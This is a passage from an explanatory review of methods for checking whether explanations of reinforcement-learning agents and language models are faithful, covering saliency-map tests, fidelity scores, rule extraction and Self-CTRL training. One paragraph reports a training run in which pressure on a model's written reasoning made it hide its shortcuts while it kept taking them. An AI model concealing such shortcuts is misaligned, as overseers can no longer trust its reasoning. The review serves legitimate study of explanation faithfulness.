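In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) tested the claim with three kinds of saliency map, including Greydanus's blurring method. If an agent has learned to aim at tunnels, a tunnel should matter to it wherever it is in the wall. The researchers used a version of the game that let them rearrange the objects while keeping every position valid. When they flipped the bricks from left to right, which moved the tunnel to the other side, the map no longer marked the tunnel in the same way. They then flipped the ball and paddle too, making the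 whole scene a mirror image of the original, but the original pattern still didn't return. When they slid the bricks sideways instead, the marking grew weaker as the tunnel moved left and stronger as it moved right.

The agent's output therefore depended heavily on where the tunnel was, not just on whether there was one. The agent might still aim at tunnels in some places, but that is a much narrower claim. The original map correctly showed that changing that part of the image changed the output, but people drew the wrong conclusion from it.

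A map can also stay nearly the same while the agent's behaviour changes. In Amidar, a maze game similar to Pac-Man, the maps often marked the displayed score as strongly as the player's character. Atrey and colleagues altered the displayed score in four ways, for example by resetting it to zero every few steps or replacing it with random numbers. The alterations reduced the agent's reward to varying degrees, but the maps hardly changed. The maps showed that the score affected the agent, but not how.

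Atrey and colleagues checked 90 papers and found 46 claims about agents that rested on saliency maps. Forty of them offered an explanation of the agent's behaviour, but only three came with further experimental evidence. Experts had made most of the untested claims, and some would be hard to test at all, such as a claim that an agent had "misunderstood" a diver as an enemy. An expert's reading of a map therefore doesn't guarantee that the explanation is true, and testing the explanation matters more than who proposes it.

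### Scoring explanations without human judges

Atrey's tests needed a person to think of each claim and rearrange the game. Xiong, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *XRL-Bench*, automated a simpler test for any method that ranks the agent's inputs by importance. If the ranking is right, wiping out the top inputs should change the agent's choice, and wiping out the bottom ones should not. Four of their scores measure fidelity:

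| Score | What the program does | Good result |
|---|---|---|
| AIM | Sets the most important inputs to zero and measures how often the agent's choice stays the same | Low |
| AUM | Does the same with the least important inputs | High |
| PGI | Adds a little random noise to the most important inputs and measures how far the agent's output moves | High |
| PGU | Does the same with the least important inputs | Low |

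AIM tests an explanation's ranking of an agent's inputs by setting the top input to zero and measuring how many of the agent's choices change. It repeats this with the top two inputs, the top three and so on, and combines the results. Suppose an agent that balances a pole on a cart relies on the pole's lean and ignores the cart's position. Setting lean to zero will change many of its choices, but setting position to zero will change none, so AIM will show that a ranking with position first is wrong.

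A fifth score measures stability by dividing the relative change in an explanation by the relative change in the input. If a 1% change in the input changes the explanation by 20%, the score is 20. A high score is a warning sign, because nearly identical situations should usually have similar explanations.

Xiong and colleagues compared seven methods on four tasks in which the agent receives a list of numbers. The table shows how often the agent's choice stayed the same in two of these tasks, for three of the methods:

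| Method | Lunar Lander, top inputs wiped | Lunar Lander, bottom inputs wiped | Flappy Bird, top inputs wiped | Flappy Bird, bottom inputs wiped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabularSHAP | 11.6% | 69.3% | 33.1% | 56.6% |
| SARFA | 38.8% | 36.3% | 59.3% | 57.3% |
| Greydanus's method | 38.2% | 35.3% | 58.4% | 56.5% |

For both saliency methods, removing the inputs ranked as important changed the agent's choice slightly less often than removing those ranked as unimportant, so by this measure the rankings were no better than random. SARFA had helped chess players solve puzzles, so a method that is useful for one task may be unfaithful on another. Greydanus's method did better on images from Breakout, where the agent's choice stayed the same 25.8% of the time without the top-ranked inputs and 38.7% without the bottom-ranked ones. A method that traces the network's output back to its inputs did better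 still, with the choice staying the same 16.2% of the time without the top-ranked inputs and 63.0% without the bottom-ranked ones.

TabularSHAP, Xiong and colleagues' own method, trains a set of decision trees to copy the agent, then explains the trees. It came first in seven of the eight comparisons that used zeros, but did less well when the program added noise. In two of the tasks, a different method came first in both noise comparisons. The choice of test affects which explanation looks most faithful.

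Both tests can give misleading results. Setting an input to zero can give the agent false information instead of removing information. In Lunar Lander, for example, an angle of zero means that the craft is upright. The agent may also never have encountered the resulting combination of inputs, and its reaction to an impossible situation may reveal little about its normal behaviour. Atrey and colleagues make the same objection to blurring parts of an image.

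Xiong and colleagues still prefer these scores to human ratings. They warn that relying too much on people's judgement can reward persuasive explanations, because people tend to favour simple ones. This fits the goal test, where simple sentences about the next move received high ratings. But a fidelity score doesn't measure whether anyone understands the explanation. In a basketball game that Xiong and colleagues used, the agent receives 520 numbers, and even a perfectly accurate ranking of them would mean nothing to most players.

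Occasionally, fixing a bug confirms an explanation. In the fighting game *Naraka: Bladepoint*, agents kept making two ordinary attacks before a special move that should have followed the first. According to TabularSHAP, the main reason was that the special move was unavailable at that moment. Engineers then found a bug that made the game treat the agent as if it had left the ground. After they fixed it, the agents learned the right sequence. This is strong evidence for that one explanation, but finding the bug required engineers.

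### Turning text back into rules

Explanations written as sentences are harder to check than rankings. The Frogger network, for example, learned its sentences from human players, so they describe how a person would justify a move. If two agents made the same move for different reasons, the network would produce the same sentence for both.

Text that follows a fixed pattern can be easier to test. The program in *Textual Explanations and Their Evaluations for Reinforcement Learning Policy*, which writes such text about phone antennas and other tasks, can turn its explanations back into rules and check them against the agent's recorded behaviour:

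1. It takes each condition in the text, such as "interference is low and signal quality is low", together with the action it is meant to explain.
2. It calculates how often the agent took that action when the condition held.
3. For each recorded state, it predicts the action with the highest total. If no condition fits the state, it uses the closest one.
4. It counts how often the prediction matches what the agent did.

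Suppose a condition held in 80 states, and the agent tilted the antenna up in 60 of them and down in 20. The condition then has a weight of 60/80 = 0.75 for tilting up and 0.25 for tilting down. If no other condition applies, the rules predict "up" all 80 times and are right 60 times.

The rules matched the agents' actions more often when the program could describe measurements in more detail. With only "low" and "high", they matched 74.7% of actions, averaged over four tasks. With five levels, such as "very low" and "medium", they matched 80.2%, but the average explanation grew from about 15 conditions to 20. In Mountain Car, the rules matched 91.6% of actions with five levels, and adjusting the boundaries between the levels raised this to 93.7%.

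Rules can match most of an agent's actions while missing one kind of action entirely. If an agent pushes left or right in 95 of 100 states and coasts in the other five, rules that never predict coasting can still match 95% of its actions. The researchers therefore also measured recall, the share of states that the rules get right for each action, averaged over the actions. In this example, recall would be (100% + 100% + 0%) / 3, or about 67%. The study's two-level rules for Mountain Car matched 87.9% of actions but had a recall of 62.7%. With five levels, recall rose to 91.6%.

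The researchers also let the rules control the task in place of the agent. In Mountain Car, the rules sometimes got the car up the hill. In pole balancing and Lunar Lander, a few wrong moves at critical moments spoiled the result. But good performance doesn't prove that an explanation is accurate. For the antennas, a set of rules that matched 70.4% of the agent's actions scored 10.88, close to the agent's 11.08. A more detailed set matched more of the actions, 80.2%, but scored only 10.10.

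An explanation with a match rate of 80% is wrong about one in five of the agent's choices, and a lay reader can't tell which ones. The program could at least print the rate beside the explanation. Even a perfect match would show only that the explanation describes what the agent does, not why. Rules about the ball's position could predict every move of a Breakout agent that relied on hints instead of the ball, as long as both led to the same moves.

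### Errors in explanations that language models write

A language model can also make a sensible guess when it lacks information. Zhang, Guo and colleagues measured how often GPT-4 did this in a simulated rescue, where an engineer clears rubble and a medic treats the victims underneath. Some agents explored every room before clearing anything, while others cleared rubble as soon as they found it. The researchers had written these policies by hand instead of training them, so they knew the true reason for each move.

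GPT-4 had to explain moves with different amounts of evidence. In one version, it had examples of the agent's past moves. In another, it had a path through a decision tree that copied the agent, which lists the checks that lead to a move, such as whether a room is unexplored. In a third version, it had neither. A human expert then marked 20 explanations for each combination. The table shows how often GPT-4 identified the strategy of the agents that explored first:

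| What GPT-4 received | Moves towards a distant goal | Moves towards a nearby goal | Moves that fit either strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Path through the decision tree | 90% | 100% | 90% |
| Examples of past moves | 40% | 70% | 0% |
| Neither | 20% | 40% | 0% |

The zeros are the most worrying figures. An engineer that walks east could be heading for rubble or for an unexplored room. With neither kind of evidence, GPT-4 correctly explained 70% of such moves by agents that cleared rubble first, but none by agents that explored first. It probably assumed that rescuers want to clear rubble. Most readers would assume the same, so they would have found the wrong explanations plausible.

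The decision path fixed most, but not all, of these errors. For moves towards a distant goal, GPT-4 named the exploring agents' strategy correctly 90% of the time but their specific goal only 25% of the time. An explanation could therefore give the right strategy and the wrong goal, and a reader would have no way to tell which part was right. Current models are much more capable than GPT-4 and would probably make better use of the examples. But when a move fits two reasons equally well, no model can tell which one the agent had without more evidence.

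*Towards Faithful Agentic XAI* (2026) reports that asking a language model whether its explanation sounds plausible doesn't make the explanation more faithful. Its method instead splits a draft explanation into single claims and tests the doubtful ones by running the agent. For example, to test the claim that the agent went to sleep because its energy was low, the program could raise the energy, run the agent again from the same moment, and drop the claim if the agent still went to sleep. Atrey's team used the same logic when they moved the tunnel, but this method doesn't need a person to design each test.

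In small tasks, a program can even calculate the right answer exactly. *Automated Testing of LLM-Based Post Hoc Explainers Using Model Checking* grades language models' explanations with a model checker, a program that works through every way a task could go and computes the probability of each outcome. Suppose the corridor robot slips and moves the wrong way one time in ten. If it starts from square 2 and always tries to go right, it will end up at the smaller coin about 11% of the time, so it would be false to explain that it always reaches the ten-point coin. Earlier work had judged such explanations only by approximate standards, such as the opinions of people or another language model. But a model checker needs an exact description of the task, which almost never exists for a busy road or a hospital.

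### Agents that write down their reasoning

Some agents are language models that developers have trained with reinforcement learning, for example by rewarding them for solving problems. Many write out their reasoning before they answer or act. Anyone can read this reasoning without an expert's help, but it may leave out what led the model to its choice.

*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that a language model produces its explanations by the same process as its answers, without special access to how that process works. Its explanations of its own choices may therefore be no more reliable than its explanations of another agent's. The usual fidelity tests are also poorly suited to these explanations, because they rely on the assumption that explaining a choice doesn't change it, and asking a language model to explain itself can change its answer.

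Training can make the written reasoning less informative. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a small training run in which pressure on a model's written reasoning made it mention its shortcuts less often, although it didn't take fewer of them.

Cheah (2026), in *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, trained two small language models to explain their answers more accurately by rewarding them for disclosing the factors that affected those answers. Scores rose from near 0 to as high as 0.66, on a scale where 0 means the factors a model mentions are unrelated to the ones that affected its answers and 1 means they match perfectly. Scores reached 0.69 on tasks the models hadn't trained on.

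### Training a model to predict itself

Pres, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Self-CTRL*, reward a model when its explanations predict its behaviour. The method works in four steps:

1. It asks the model a general question, such as how it handles requests that involve discrimination, and collects several possible explanations.
2. Separately, it gives the model an actual request of that kind and records the response. The model doesn't see its explanation while responding, or its response while explaining.
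3. It scores each explanation by how well it predicts the response.
4. It uses reinforcement learning to make the high-scoring explanations more likely.

The method can also make an explanation true by changing the model to match it. It keeps the explanation fixed and rewards responses that fit it.

The researchers first tried the method on imaginary coins, where they could calculate the score exactly. They trained a language model to produce flips for 100 named coins, each with its own chance of landing heads. They also taught the model the chance for half of the coins. For the rest, it saw only flips and had to work out how often it was producing heads.

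Suppose the model produces heads, heads, tails, heads for one coin. If it gives the coin's chance of heads as 0.75, the probability of that sequence is 0.75 × 0.75 × 0.25 × 0.75, or about 0.105. If it gives 0.5, the probability is 0.5⁴, or about 0.063. The first statement predicts the flips better and so earns a higher reward, without anyone having to tell the model the right answer.

Before this training, the model could imitate the coins but couldn't describe them well. The researchers measured how well the chances it stated matched its own flips using R², which is 1 for a perfect match and 0 if the statements are no better than giving the average for every coin. On ten coins held out of the training, R² rose from 0.24 to 0.64. This was about as good as a model trained on the true chances for 90 coins, which reached 0.62 on the same ten.

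The second test used requests that a chatbot might refuse. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct described what it would and wouldn't do for ten kinds of request, such as requests for hate speech. No formula can score a rule written in ordinary language, so the same model acted as a jury, with each juror following a different school of ethics. The more precise the rule, the more the jurors should agree.

To test the trained model, the researchers had another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, read its explanations and write new requests that the trained model should refuse or accept if the explanations were true. Before training on its explanations, the model refused only 36% of the requests it should have refused. Afterward, it refused 92% of them and still accepted 99% of the requests it should have accepted.

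Gemini also predicted the model's response to 400 borderline requests, with and without the explanations. The researchers scored the explanations by dividing the improvement in Gemini's accuracy by the largest improvement possible. For example, if Gemini were right 60% of the time without an explanation and 90% with one, the score would be 0.3/0.4 = 0.75. The untrained model's explanations scored −0.09, so they made Gemini's predictions slightly worse. Training raised the score to 0.81.

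Training the behaviour instead cut the share of harmful requests that got past the model from 15% to 0.5%, but raised refusals of harmless requests from 1% to 10%. It also made the model's explanations less useful for prediction, with a score of −0.29. Training both at once gave a score of 0.66 and let 3.5% of harmful requests through.

These are the best results so far for explanations that need no expert, but Gemini, not lay people, read the explanations. The tests also covered only single replies, not long tasks with many actions. An explanation that predicts a refusal may still give the wrong reason for it, although someone deciding whether to rely on a system often needs only a correct prediction.

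The method can also reward explanations that are true but empty. In early attempts, the model's explanations often gave "be safe" as the rule for every situation. This may have been accurate under the model's own standard of safety, but it would not help a reader predict the model's behavior. To prevent such explanations, the researchers had to ask for specific information and add further rewards. The training also needs requests on both sides of each rule. Another model, Qwen3-8B, refused so few requests by default that its rules about refusing went untested.

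Pres and colleagues expect the method to miss behaviour that is too rare to appear often in training, and they did not test requests designed to trick the model. A lay reader would have particular trouble noticing these omissions, because the explanation would be right in nearly every case they could check.
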